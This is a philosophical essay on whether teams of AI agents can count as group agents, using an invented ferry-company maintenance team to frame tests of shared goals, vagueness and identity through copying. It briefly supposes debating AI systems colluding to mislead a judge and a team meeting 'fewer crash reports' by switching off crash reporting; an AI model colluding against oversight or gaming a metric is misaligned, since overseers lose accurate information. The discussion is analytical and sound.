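The table applies the conditions to a typical system of each type. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their causal test on teams of language models but do not run it, so the entries on predictive gain are estimates.

| Type | Group-level representation | Group-level goal | Procedure for resolving conflicts | Organisation | Predictive gain over modelling the members | Self-maintenance |
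|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples with a vote | No | No | No | A counting rule | Little | No |
| Fixed pipeline | For one case at a time | No | Rarely | Fixed roles | Little | No |
| Debate or group chat | The transcript | Usually one question | Yes, for that question | Turns, with a vote or a judge | Usually little | No |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The plan and the reports | Yes | Yes, through the orchestrator | Strong, but dependent on one member | Large over the subagents, small over the orchestrator | No |
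| Long-running team | The repository, tests and notes | Yes | Partly | Shared rules and records | Large | Only of its records |
| Open network | No | No | None in common | The platform's rules | None | No |

When a voting ensemble reaches a majority answer, the program prints it and the instances stop. The answer is not a group belief, because it never combines with other states to guide what the group does next. Someone who knows how often a single instance gives each answer can also work out how the vote will probably go.

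The file on an insurance claim is a better candidate for a representation, because the later components of the pipeline act on what the first one recorded. But the goal of settling claims correctly still belongs to the developer, much as the goal of making a single heap belonged to the robots' designer. If the letters started going to the wrong addresses, every component would keep doing what it did before.

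A debate usually ends once the agents have answered one question, whereas a long group chat like the AI Village is closer to a long-running team. In some debates, group agency would be a fault. One proposed safety method has two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this works only if the debaters really are opponents. If they colluded, they might become one agent with some other goal, such as getting the judge to accept a convenient falsehood.

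Treating the long-running team as an agent greatly improves prediction because each session starts with an empty context. A model of the agents alone can't predict what the next session will do, but someone who knows the plan and the failing tests often can. Moen could treat the repository as part of each agent's surroundings, and a model of the agents and the repository together would predict just as well. But that model has to change whenever the developer switches to a different AI model, and the group-level description may not. The team resolves only some conflicts. Tests catch changes that break the program, but they didn't reveal that all 16 of Carlini's agents were fixing the same bug. The team keeps its code and notes in order, but someone else pays for the computers and restarts the sessions.

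An open network can look more unified than it is. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform where more than two million registered AI agents post, comment and vote. Individual posts stayed very different from one another, even though their average content soon became almost the same from one day to the next. The agents hardly changed in response to votes or replies, no lasting leaders emerged, and when agents named influential figures, they often made them up. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory. The study shows that size and constant interaction are not enough to make a network a group agent. It does not rule out that a network could become one, because Moltbook gave its agents no common task.

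### Where the theories disagree

A functionalist could count the orchestrated and long-running teams as group agents if changes to their plans and records actually change what their members do. The ensemble, the pipeline and the network would not qualify. A debate would qualify only while its members worked on the question, if at all.

Interpretivists may count more teams as agents. A voting ensemble that answers well is easy to predict from the intentional stance, because we can expect it to answer any question correctly if the question is not too hard. An interpretivist who wants to exclude the ensemble has to require that group-level predictions be better than predictions based on the members. An interpretivist also cannot distinguish an orchestrated team from a single model that would always send the user the same report. List avoids this problem because he treats successful interpretation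 only as evidence of agency.

Enactivists would deny that any of the six types is an agent, since none secures the conditions for its own existence, and a better plan or a stricter reviewer would not change that. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, summarises a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers at which Barandiaran described current AI as intelligence without agency.

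### An invented case: the maintenance team

Suppose six AI agents maintain the ferry company's booking program. A coordinator assigns tasks, four workers carry them out, and a reviewer can reject any change. The agents keep the program in a repository and their plans in a task ledger, which gives the priority of each task and the reasons for it. All six run on the same model.

The first task in the ledger is to speed up the search page. The ledger lists a slow database as the cause, so two workers are preparing to move the data to a faster one. A third is measuring how long each part of the program takes, and the fourth is updating the help pages. The second task is to fix a bug that delays refunds. A developer now intervenes in four ways, restarting the team from the same saved state each time.

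| Intervention | Outcome that supports a group agent | Outcome that supports an aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the two workers who are moving the data | The new workers continue the move and keep to the team's earlier decisions | The new workers start again with plans of their own |
| Insert a test result showing that the database is fast | The team checks the result, corrects the ledger and stops the move | Only the worker who saw the result changes what it does |
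| Put the refund bug first in the ledger | The team turns to refunds together, or together questions the change | Some agents follow the new order, others follow the old one, and nobody notices |
| Remove the coordinator | Another agent takes over the role and continues the plan | The workers finish their separate tasks and stop, or each goes its own way |

A team's survival when its workers are replaced is, by itself, weak evidence that it is an agent. A flock of boids also survives the loss of members, and developers often make subagents interchangeable. *AOrchestra* (2026), for example, describes an agent by its instructions, context, tools and model, and its orchestrator assembles a new subagent for each subtask. The developer should test whether the team's decisions survive, using one that a newcomer would be unlikely to make unprompted, such as a rule in the ledger against changing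 the payment code on Fridays. She should also start two workers that cannot read the ledger. If they make the same choices anyway, it is probably because all the agents run on the same model.

In the second test, the result has to affect agents that did not see it and decisions it does not mention, such as an order for a larger database server. If the ledger now lists a different cause but the two workers keep moving the data, the ledger only describes the work and does not guide it. The developer should also insert an irrelevant result, perhaps about the size of the company's logo, because a team that changed its plan after every new entry would not be responding to evidence.

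The third test measures whether the team arrives at one response, not whether it obeys. Given the reasons in the ledger for putting the search page first, a team with rational unity might ask who changed the order and why. For comparison, the developer could tell just one worker that refunds now come first. In a group agent, the coordinator or reviewer should notice the conflict with the ledger and settle it.

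Work stopping when the coordinator disappears does not prove that the coordinator was the only agent, since the ferry company might also halt if all its managers left on the same day. A more informative test is to replace the coordinator with one that runs on a different model and can read the ledger but not its predecessor's context. If the new coordinator continues a plan it would not have chosen itself, the plan was the team's. The plan was the first coordinator's if the new one has to start over because the old plan existed only in its predecessor's context.

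### Is the orchestrator the only agent?

A sceptic may say that the orchestrator is the only agent in an orchestrated team and that the subagents are its tools. Some software is built on this idea. *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents a framework whose code defines a subagent as a type of tool. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), programming products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let only the main agent delegate.

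Some experimental evidence also supports the objection. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) paired an orchestrator of 8 billion parameters with subagents of 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. When the orchestrator could reason before acting, the teams scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Larger subagents added almost nothing, as we would expect if they were doing simple errands. The paper concludes that the orchestrator limits such teams more than the subagents do.

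Calling the members of a team "subagents" doesn't settle whether the team is an agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) calls a subagent "a first-class agent in its own right", with its own persona, instructions and workflow, and *AOrchestra* describes orchestrators and subagents by the same four parts. But even if the subagents are agents, the team may not be one, as in the case of the ship owner, who did the thinking even though her crew were all agents.

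The best reply is that a coordinator may have to follow a plan it did not make and rely on judgments it did not reach. The developer can check the first point by replacing the coordinator, as in the fourth test. For the second, suppose the worker timing the program reports that the fault lies in the search page, not the database. The developer could rerun the team and give the coordinator the raw measurements instead of the report. If the coordinator reliably draws the same conclusion, the worker contributed little more than measurements. If it does not, the team's conclusion depended on the worker's reasoning.

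The objection is probably right about many short-lived teams, in which an orchestrator sends out a few searches, writes a report and stops. It is much weaker against a team whose plan passes from one coordinator to the next, and it doesn't apply to Carlini's compiler team, which had no orchestrator.

### Does the goal belong to the user?

Someone who accepts that the whole team does the work may still say that the team has no goal of its own. At the symposium that Facal summarises, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, whereas people assign AI systems their goals. Marion Korosec-Serfaty made a related point using Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get their purposes from outside.

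List compares the designer of an AI system to a parent. Parents help to make their children who they are, but an adult child is a separate agent, and we do not normally hold the parents responsible for what he or she does. The comparison is imperfect because parents do not usually assign their adult children daily tasks, but employers do assign tasks to employees, who are still agents. Jeff Sebo warned at the same symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to people, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

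A goal can come from outside and still belong to the agent that pursues it, as with the tidying robot. But to show that a particular team has adopted a user's goal, we need a case in which the team's goal and the user's might differ.

Suppose the ferry company's manager wants the program to crash less often, so she asks the maintenance team for fewer crash reports. The coordinator records the goal in the ledger as fewer reports, and a worker proposes switching off the reporting system. If the reviewer approves this, and later workers keep the system off because of the goal in the ledger, the team is pursuing something the manager never wanted. Her intentions explain why the team started, but we need the goal in the ledger to predict what it will do next.

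The developer can then correct the ledger without giving the agents any new instructions. If the agents turn the reports back on and start fixing the crashes, the goal in the ledger was guiding the team. If each of the six agents keeps following its own reading of the manager's message, the team has no group goal. The goal remains the manager's alone only if the team does nothing without her, for example because she chooses every task and the agents stop when she does.

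### Is the team only imitating teams?

The maintenance team might write in its ledger, "We have decided to postpone the release." Language models learn from text, much of it by people who work in teams, so they could produce this sentence whether or not the team had decided anything. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. If that is right, the ledger entry may only reproduce how human teams talk.

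There is evidence that such imitation occurs. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents on Moltbook drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. In Riedl's guessing game, one agent justified its first guess by citing its experience with cattle, which was part of its persona and not something it had actually had.

But imitation can also change what agents do. Agents with personas differed from one another in their guesses more consistently than agents without them, so the personas affected their choices as well as their explanations. The best reply to the objection is therefore to ignore what the team calls itself and look at the effects of its statements. If the team announces a postponement in the ledger, the worker that prepares releases should stop, the reviewer should reject an early release, and an agent that starts the next day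 should keep to the new date.

Riedl's method is one way to check whether apparent coordination is real. It compares the agents' guesses with two scrambled versions of the same data. One version mixes up which agent made which guess, and the other shifts each agent's guesses in time so that they no longer line up with the others'. If a measure of coordination is just as high in the scrambled data, it is not detecting coordination between the agents.

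A developer can also test whether the wording matters. She could tell the maintenance agents to write "I" instead of "we" and repeat the four interventions. If the outcomes stay the same, the team's unity did not depend on the word. She could also tell a group of rival trading agents to say "we". They would probably go on trading for their separate owners, in which case their use of "we" would not be evidence of a common goal.

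Unusual rules can also help show whether agents are following the ledger or imitating typical software teams. Suppose the ledger requires two reviews for every task whose number is divisible by seven. Ordinary writing about software teams is unlikely to lead an agent to do this, so if new workers follow the rule and stop when someone deletes it, the ledger is the better explanation of their behaviour.

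For a single agent, researchers can look inside the model as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid towards a goal. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the task and was robust to changes in irrelevant features of the grid, but misleading cues that resembled goals biased it. Its internal states encoded a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. Before the model reasoned about a move, these states also carried information about its longer-term plan. Afterwards, the information was more specific to the next action. At least on a functionalist account of belief, these findings are hard to reconcile with the view that such models only reproduce patterns of words.

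Hattiangadi could answer that no amount of this evidence constitutes a real belief or desire. Like Velasquez's demand for a conscious mind, that objection would apply to each agent as much as to the team, so changing the ledger, the workers or the coordinator could not settle it.

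## Can a group be an agent to a degree?

The maintenance team might keep to its ledger in seven reruns out of ten, or pass three of the developer's four tests and fail the other. It is tempting to call such a team partly an agent, but that could mean several things:

- Agency may come in amounts, as height does, so that one team simply has more of it than another.
- Being an agent may be a yes-or-no matter with an unclear border, as being tall is. A man of 1.8 metres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, even though we know his exact height.
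- "Agency" may cover several properties that vary independently, as "fitness" covers strength, stamina and suppleness. A weightlifter and a marathon runner are both fit, and it may be pointless to ask which is fitter.

These ideas are compatible, but they call for different work. Measuring amounts of group agency requires a common scale, and no one has one. The percentages from the simulated votes on pollution, for example, measure how well a model fits, not how much agency the group has. If the border between agents and mere aggregates is unclear, a better scale will not make it clear. If group agency involves several properties, we have to measure each one separately.

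### From a vote to a team in small steps

Suppose that every Monday the ferry company asks a voting ensemble of nine language-model instances how many sailings to run to the island on Saturday. The ensemble is an aggregate, but a developer then makes four additions:

1. Feedback: the instances learn how many passengers the company left on the quay last Saturday.
2. Memory: a file keeps each week's answer, the reasons for it and the result, and the next week's instances read it.
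3. Conflict repair: a tenth instance compares each new answer with the file and sends it back if they conflict, for example if the team proposes seven sailings after recording that there is crew for only six.
4. Control over its plan: the team keeps its own list of questions to settle and can change it. It might decide to find out why August is so busy before it says any more about Saturdays.

After a year, the team has forecasts, targets and policies that none of its current instances wrote, and it is a good candidate for a group agent. But it is hard to say which addition made it one, because each can be found alone in a simpler system. A thermostat has feedback, an archive has memory, accounting software can reject entries that do not balance, and a program that draws its next task at random follows nobody else's plan. The additions also depend on one another. Without the file, the tenth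 instance would have no earlier answers to check against, and the list of questions would disappear every Monday.

Someone who agrees with Rovane might still choose conflict repair, because it gives the team a single point of view. But the developer could add conflict repair gradually too. With the other three additions in place, the tenth instance could check one answer in a hundred, then two, and so on until it checked them all. Few people would say the team became an agent when the rate rose from 50% to 51%.

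This is a version of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs small steps along a single dimension that decides whether the word applies, and the word must be true at one end and false at the other. The hundred rates of checking fit this description, at least for someone who thinks that conflict repair decides whether a group is an agent. The developer's four additions do not, because they are large and of different kinds. Our failure to find the decisive one may only mean that a group agent needs several of them together.

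Gradual growth also makes it easier to solve Townsend's puzzle about how a group could reason its way into being an agent. A team that repairs a few of its conflicts could use that limited ability to set up a better check, and so help build itself before it is clearly an agent.

### Where would the line be?

According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, one of the small steps creates an agent, perhaps the step from 37% to 38%, but nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, who defends this theory, holds that a word's sharp boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use it, and that nobody can know the whole pattern of use. This is harder to accept for "group agent" than for "tall", because hardly anyone has had to decide whether to apply the term to a team like this one.

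Supervaluationists think that our use of a word lets us draw its boundary anywhere within a range. Suppose we could draw the line for "group agent" anywhere between 20% and 80% without misusing the term. A team that checks 90% of its answers is then a group agent wherever we draw the line, and a team that checks 10% is not. At 50%, it is neither true nor false that the team is a group agent. It is still true that some step makes the difference, because the line falls somewhere wherever we draw it, but this isn't true of any particular step. That would explain why each step looks harmless, though it is strange that both claims could hold.

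Other philosophers put the borderline teams in a third category, for which there is no fact of the matter. Learning more about the team at 50% would not tell the developer whether it was an agent. But the third category needs borders too, and it is no easier to say at what rate a team stops being clearly an aggregate and becomes a borderline case. Degree theorists avoid categories by letting the statement "this team is an agent" become gradually truer, but they then have to justify the particular numbers they assign to its degrees of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

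None of these theories gives the developer a way to classify the team in the middle, but a team that is hard to classify isn't necessarily a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that no inquiry could settle from cases that are unclear only when judged by one method. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down from the rib cage, even if the boundary isn't obvious from the outside. Similarly, a team with an impressive ledger may seem to be a borderline case until someone replaces the workers and finds that the new ones ignore the ledger.

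### One threshold or several dimensions?

Pettit requires a group's attitudes to be robust but does not say how robust. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* interprets List and Pettit as treating group agency as a threshold concept with fuzzy boundaries, and suggests that joint action and group agency probably lie on a spectrum. A team can be hard to place on that spectrum, as the paper's example of the 1991–92 Chicago Bulls shows. The players acted jointly on the court, while the Bulls as a corporation made brand deals and issued press releases.

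Several writers on AI no longer place agents on a single scale of agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe each agent as a point in a space whose dimensions include representation, planning and learning. They count a sponge larva as an agent, though one with low values on these dimensions, because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef but cannot plan. They add that an organised group can be an agent in its own right.

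Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity depends on whether it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality on the range of tasks it can do. They scored four systems, all of them now old:

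| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* measures agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. In Dung's strict sense, one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

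Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, this rule ranks only three of the six pairs. Claude is ahead of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the car is ahead of AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but Claude is more general. Adding up the scores would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but that assumes a level of autonomy counts exactly as much as a level of generality.

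### Which dimensions carry over to groups?

Planning and goal complexity can be applied to groups fairly easily, provided that the group does the planning. A pipeline can pursue a goal with many parts, but only because its developer divided the goal into those parts.

Dung defines efficacy as affecting the world without anyone else's mediation. A group always acts through its members, so for this definition to fit groups, its members can't count as "anyone else". Even then, high efficacy is poor evidence of group agency, since humanity is changing the climate without being a group agent. Generality can also mislead. A large crowd probably contains someone who can set a bone and someone who can repair an engine, but the crowd as a group has these abilities only if it has some way of giving each job to the right person.

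We need two scores for a group's autonomy, one for independence from the user and one for independence from any single member. Outside control of a single AI system usually comes from a user or developer. A group can be free of that control and still depend entirely on one member, as the ship owner's crew does.

Dung suggests that intentionality may require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Unlike a voting ensemble, a team could do this if it recorded its reasons and a reviewer could challenge them.

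Neither list has a separate score for consistency, perhaps because we tend to assume the parts of a single system serve the same goal. *Agency from a causal perspective* does include coherence, and proposes measuring it by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to another. It also notes that more intelligence does not necessarily make a system more coherent. This is even clearer with groups, since two highly capable departments can still double-book a ship. Members can also refuse to go along with a group's decision, so groups need what Pettit calls individual acquiescence.

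### Two teams with different strengths

Suppose the ferry company has two teams of AI agents, one for the timetable and one for marketing. A developer plants 20 contradictions in each team's records and counts how many the team corrects. She also looks at 20 decisions by each team and counts how many it made without asking the manager.

| | Timetable team | Marketing team |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions corrected | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
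| Decisions made without the manager | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The marketing team runs campaigns for weeks by itself, but it may advertise a night sailing on one page and deny on another that the sailing exists. The timetable team rarely contradicts itself, but it asks the manager about almost everything.

Which team is more of an agent depends on how we weight the two scores. The marketing team leads by 26 to 22 if we simply add them, but the timetable team leads by 41 to 34 if we count consistency double, and no fact about the teams determines which weights to use. Similarly, we may be unable to say which of two colour patches is redder when one is brighter and the other is closer to pure red in hue. But a third team that scored 19 and 18 would be ahead of both on these two dimensions.

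The timetable team's low independence may not count against its agency at all, unless the manager does the planning herself and the team only fills in the details.

### Drawing a line for a purpose

When people need a yes-or-no answer, they can still give one if they state what the classification is for, which dimensions matter for that purpose and where they have put the cut-off.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether to correct mistakes in a team's records or in its individual agents. Consistency matters most for this choice, because correcting the records will do little if the agents don't adjust their other decisions to match. She might treat a team as a group agent if it corrects at least 15 of the 20 contradictions. The timetable team qualifies and the marketing team does not.

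If she wants to know how closely the manager should supervise each team, independence from the user matters more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. With a cut-off of 10 decisions out of 20, the marketing team needs continuous monitoring and the timetable team does not. Several hundred rival trading agents would also pass that cut-off without being a group agent, so a high score for independence is not enough for group agency. On Dung's account, a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent, so a group must have some goal of its own before its other scores can count towards group agency.

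The law already uses different thresholds for different purposes. Fourie points out that children can hold rights and duties but generally cannot make contracts, and that the threshold for moral agency is especially high. An age limit stipulates who counts as a child instead of reporting what the word ordinarily means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge such a cut-off by whether it is simple, keeps most of our existing usage and proves fruitful. The developer's cut-off of 15 is simple enough, and it will prove fruitful if teams above it usually change their behaviour when someone corrects their records and teams below it usually do not.

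### Is agency then a matter of convenience?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes instead that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing.

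The objection matters in practice because a company could choose a cut-off that made its AI team an agent when it wanted to blame the team, and a different one that didn't when it wanted credit for the team's work.

But we can choose a question without choosing its answer, just as a legislature can set the voting age without changing how old anyone is. Suppose we count the manager as part of the timetable team. Her approvals are then internal, and the number of decisions made without outside help may rise from 3 to 20. Both this score and the earlier one can be correct, because the team with the manager is a different system from the team without her. Others can require the company that wants to avoid blame to set its cut-off before anything goes wrong and apply the same one to every team.

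Dung leaves open whether an account's usefulness is evidence that it captures the nature of agency, or whether usefulness is all we can ask of an account. If it is all we can ask, the objection is partly right, because nothing beyond usefulness makes 15 a better cut-off than 14. But the developer can still be wrong. If she classifies a team as an aggregate and replaces an agent that made a mistake, but the ledger leads the new agent to repeat it, her classification has not served the purpose she chose it for.

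## What keeps a group agent the same when its members change?

To test the maintenance team, the developer replaced its workers and then its coordinator, and checked whether the team kept to its earlier decisions. This test assumes that the team was still the same one afterwards, because a new team made up of the new agents would have had no earlier decisions to keep to.

"Same" here means one and the same, not just alike. A ferry is still the same ship after a new coat of paint, but twin ferries are two ships even though they are alike. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) points out that knowing whether a group is still the same helps us decide whether it is responsible for its past actions. If the ferry company's whole board resigns before August, the hotel owner will still expect the ten sailings a week that the company promised.

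A set with different members is a different set, so the set of Ann, Ben and Carla is not the set of Ann, Ben and Dan. List and Pettit call a collection a group only if it can stay the same while its members change, and they say we can identify a group agent over time by how its beliefs and desires develop. For example, the ferry company may correct last year's forecast in this year's. Lewis-Martin objects that we have to know what the system is before we can say whose beliefs are developing. Similar beliefs are not enough to identify the same agent, since two rival companies might make identical forecasts. This year's forecast has to come from last year's in some suitable way, and the theories below differ on what that way is.

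### A court with nine new judges

Suppose all nine judges of a supreme court retire in the same year. Nine new judges take their places, keep the court's precedents and finish its pending cases. Almost everyone would call it the same court.

Katherine Ritchie, whose theory Lasagni develops, treats an organised group as a structure of connected positions together with the people who occupy them. A court survives a change of judges because the new judges occupy the same positions. But a position can require a particular person. Lasagni's example is the band Florence and the Machine, which has changed its musicians but would probably not be the same band without its singer, Florence Welch.

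A group's structure can change too. In 2020 Italy decided to cut its parliament from 945 members to 600. Lasagni thinks it is still the same parliament, because a group survives any change that is compatible with whatever its structure is based on, in this case the constitution. By the same reasoning, a committee can switch from majority voting to unanimity if its charter allows both. If the charter forbids unanimity and the members adopt it anyway, Lasagni concludes that a different committee has replaced the old one. This is hard to accept, because we would normally say that the committee had broken its charter, which it can do only if it still exists.

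Tuomela holds that a group lasts as long as the people in its positions accept its purpose. If Jean joins John and Jane in painting their house and John then leaves, the group continues as long as Jane and Jean still accept its purpose. The new judges keep the court going if they accept the task of deciding cases under the law. If they ran a betting shop from the courtroom instead, the court would no longer exist, even with all nine seats filled. But many courts have the same purpose, and a group can survive a change of purpose. For example, a charity that fights one disease may turn to another once there is a vaccine for the first.

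On Lewis-Martin's account, a group lasts as long as its processes keep one another going. In a court, clerks prepare cases, judges decide them, and the decisions bring in new appeals. New judges can take over from old ones and keep this cycle going. However, a court usually depends on outsiders to appoint its judges, much as the painting firm depended on John's aunt. The self-sustaining system may therefore be the whole state, including the court.

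Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, holds that members are material parts of an organisation, as an engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle. On this view, a court is located wherever its judges are, and it can change judges as a motorcycle can get a new engine. Berrutti (2026) objects that parthood, unlike membership, is transitive. A judge's arm is part of the judge, so if the judge is part of the court, the arm is too, but the arm is not a member of the court. Berrutti proposes that members constitute a group without being its parts, in a sense that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker developed. The usual example of constitution is a lump of bronze that constitutes a statue.

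Collins could reply that the arm is part of the court without being a member. In any case, we cannot tell from either parthood or constitution whether the court in December is the one that existed in January. Collins suggests that a later structure is the same organisation as an earlier one if it descends from it "in the right way", and Berrutti's proposal would need a similar condition.

Other philosophers think that a group is many things, namely its members. This seems to imply that a group ceases to exist whenever a member retires. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, agrees that a group is many things but takes them to be roles, such as chief justice and associate justice, rather than the people who play them. A court can therefore survive a change of justices, because different people can play the same roles. Two separate committees can also have identical members,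 because the same people can play two sets of roles. The difficulty returns when a group adds or abolishes a role, because it then consists of different roles. Pagano is inclined to think that groups can survive such changes, but leaves the problem for other work.

Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, compares groups with material things. A river contains different water every day, and on Fine's theory a principle picks out the water that makes up the river at each moment. Ferrario, Masolo and Porello, in *Organisations and Variable Embodiments*, point out that Fine does not say what the principle is. For organisations, they propose that it depends on the history of decisions. If *s* is the state of an organisation and do(*a*, *s*) is the state that results from action *a*, then a different state *s*′ can come next in the life of the same organisation only if:

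*s*′ = do(*a*, *s*) for some action *a* that was permitted in *s*

In their example, an organisation whose president is John makes Paul a second president and then removes John. Each step was open to the organisation at the time, so it is still the same organisation. Its members, roles, rules and goals could all change in this way. The court would therefore survive nine lawful appointments, but not a coup in which soldiers put nine officers on the bench.

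This explains what descent "in the right way" might be, though the condition is too strict. A judge's death changes the court without being anyone's decision, so the history has to include events as well as decisions.

Ritchie's theory seems to imply that if all nine judges died on the same day, the court would not exist until their successors arrived, because nobody would occupy its positions. Strohmaier (2019), in *There Are no Empty Groups*, notes that theories on which groups consist of physical parts had not yet dealt with supposed cases of groups without members. Pagano's roles might still exist while nobody plays them, but it is unclear whether that is enough for the court to exist.

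### Is a subagent a member, an organ or an episode?

A court rarely has no judges, but an AI team may have no running instances every night. It seems reasonable to say that the team pauses, as long as the ledger survives and the next morning's agents will act on it. How much of the team is left overnight also depends on how its agents were related to it, which is especially unclear for subagents that exist for only a few minutes.

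A subagent might be a member of its team, as a judge is a member of a court. It would then be an agent with a role in the team, and the team's earlier decisions would bind it. This description fits the maintenance team's reviewer, which can reject a change that the coordinator wants and whose successor takes over the same standards. If most subagents are members, a team may have hundreds of members in a day, with hardly any of the morning's members still there in the evening. The team's roles and records then have to provide nearly all of its continuity.

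A subagent might instead be an organ, like an eye, which does a job for the whole but has no goals of its own. A subagent that only looks up ferry fares and returns a list may be an organ. If every component of a team were an organ, the team could still be an agent, but not a group agent, because none of its components would be agents. Replacing a subagent would then be like replacing a part of the tidying robot. If an organ misread a fare, only the team would be responsible for the mistake, whereas a member that misread it might share the responsibility.

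Finally, a subagent's run might be part of the orchestrator's own activity, like a sum someone works out on scrap paper. This view is appealing when both run on the same model and the orchestrator writes the instructions and reads the result. There would then be only one agent, so the team would lose no member when the subagent stopped. The agent would last only as long as the orchestrator did, unless a new orchestrator could count as the old one continuing its work.

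A subagent that runs on the same model as the orchestrator still has its own context, so the shared model alone doesn't make it an episode in the orchestrator's thinking. If the subagent can defend its conclusion when the orchestrator questions it, and sometimes changes the plan as a result, it is more like a colleague than scrap paper. A team can include both a reviewer that is a member and a fare-checker that is an organ.

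### Four changes to the maintenance team

Suppose the coordinator, the reviewer and at least some of the workers are members. The table shows what each account implies if the developer replaces all six agents but keeps the ledger, moves the agents to a new model, erases the ledger but leaves the agents running, or copies everything and runs both copies. For the self-sustaining process account, suppose the team also earns the rent for its servers, since otherwise it would not be an agent on that account.

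| What has to last | New agents, same ledger | New model | Same agents, no ledger | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and goals that develop | Same team | Same, if it builds on its earlier views | Same, if the agents remember enough | Both qualify |
| A structure of positions | Same | Same, unless a position requires the old model | Same, if the positions remain | Both qualify |
| A shared purpose | Same, if the new agents accept it | Same, if the agents still accept it | Same, if they still know it | Both qualify |
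| A self-sustaining process | Same, if the work continues | Same, if the work continues | Same, if they can still earn the rent | Both qualify, if each earns its rent |
| A whole that has members as parts, or that they constitute | Same, with suitable descent | Same, with suitable descent | Same | Unclear |
| A plurality of roles | Same | Same | Same, if the roles remain | Depends on the wider system |
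| A history of decisions | Same, if the rules allow the replacement | Same, if the rules allow the upgrade | Same, if the history can include accidents | Both qualify |

Replacing the agents is the easiest case and closely resembles the nine retirements. But if the new agents ignore the ledger, they may fill the old roles without continuing the team's beliefs and goals.

An upgrade simultaneously changes how every member thinks. The court would face something similar if all nine new judges had a different legal philosophy. They might overturn many precedents, but they would have to treat those precedents as the court's own and give reasons for departing from them. The upgraded team might likewise reread the reasons for moving to a faster database, find them weak and cancel the move, in which case the team has changed its mind. If it just started another project, we would have less reason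 to say it had reconsidered the first one.

Erasing the ledger removes the team's common record but leaves its members and structure unchanged. The six agents may have enough in their contexts to rewrite most of it. But if each worker remembers only its own task, nobody knows why the search page came first or what the team had promised the manager. According to Ferrario and colleagues, an organisation's identity depends on its history, wherever that history is recorded. If so, the team is still the same one, but it has lost its memory. By List and Pettit's standard, it has at least partly lost what made it identifiable as an agent.

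### Why copying is the hardest case

In the other three cases the team loses something, and the accounts differ on whether it can survive the loss. Copying removes nothing, so both teams start with the same ledger, contexts, roles, purpose and past. On Monday evening they would make the same plans, but by Wednesday one has moved the data to a new database and the other has decided not to.

Copies A and B cannot both be the original team. If the original were identical to both, A and B would be identical to each other. But the developer can shut down A while B keeps working, so they are two teams. Any account on which a suitable structure, purpose or history is enough for being the same team therefore leads to a contradiction, unless it includes a way to choose between the copies.

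If we say that A, the team on the original server, is the old one, then whether B is the old team depends on whether A also exists, even though A makes no difference to anything B thinks or does. Had the developer moved the team to another server and left nothing behind, we would have said that it survived the move. Lasagni reports Ritchie's suggestion that causal origin may matter, but both copies come from the same team. On Pagano's account, a group's place in a wider social system helps make it the group it is. If the ferry company connects only A to its booking program, A has the old team's place. If it connects both, we can't use their places to decide which is the old team.

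Human groups split too, but a political party that splits has to divide its members, money and offices, and one side often gets most of them. The nearest comparison is a person who divides into two. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1971 that such a person could have everything that matters in survival without being identical to either resulting person. Something similar may be true of the team, and for many purposes the developer can ask what each copy inherits without deciding which is the original.

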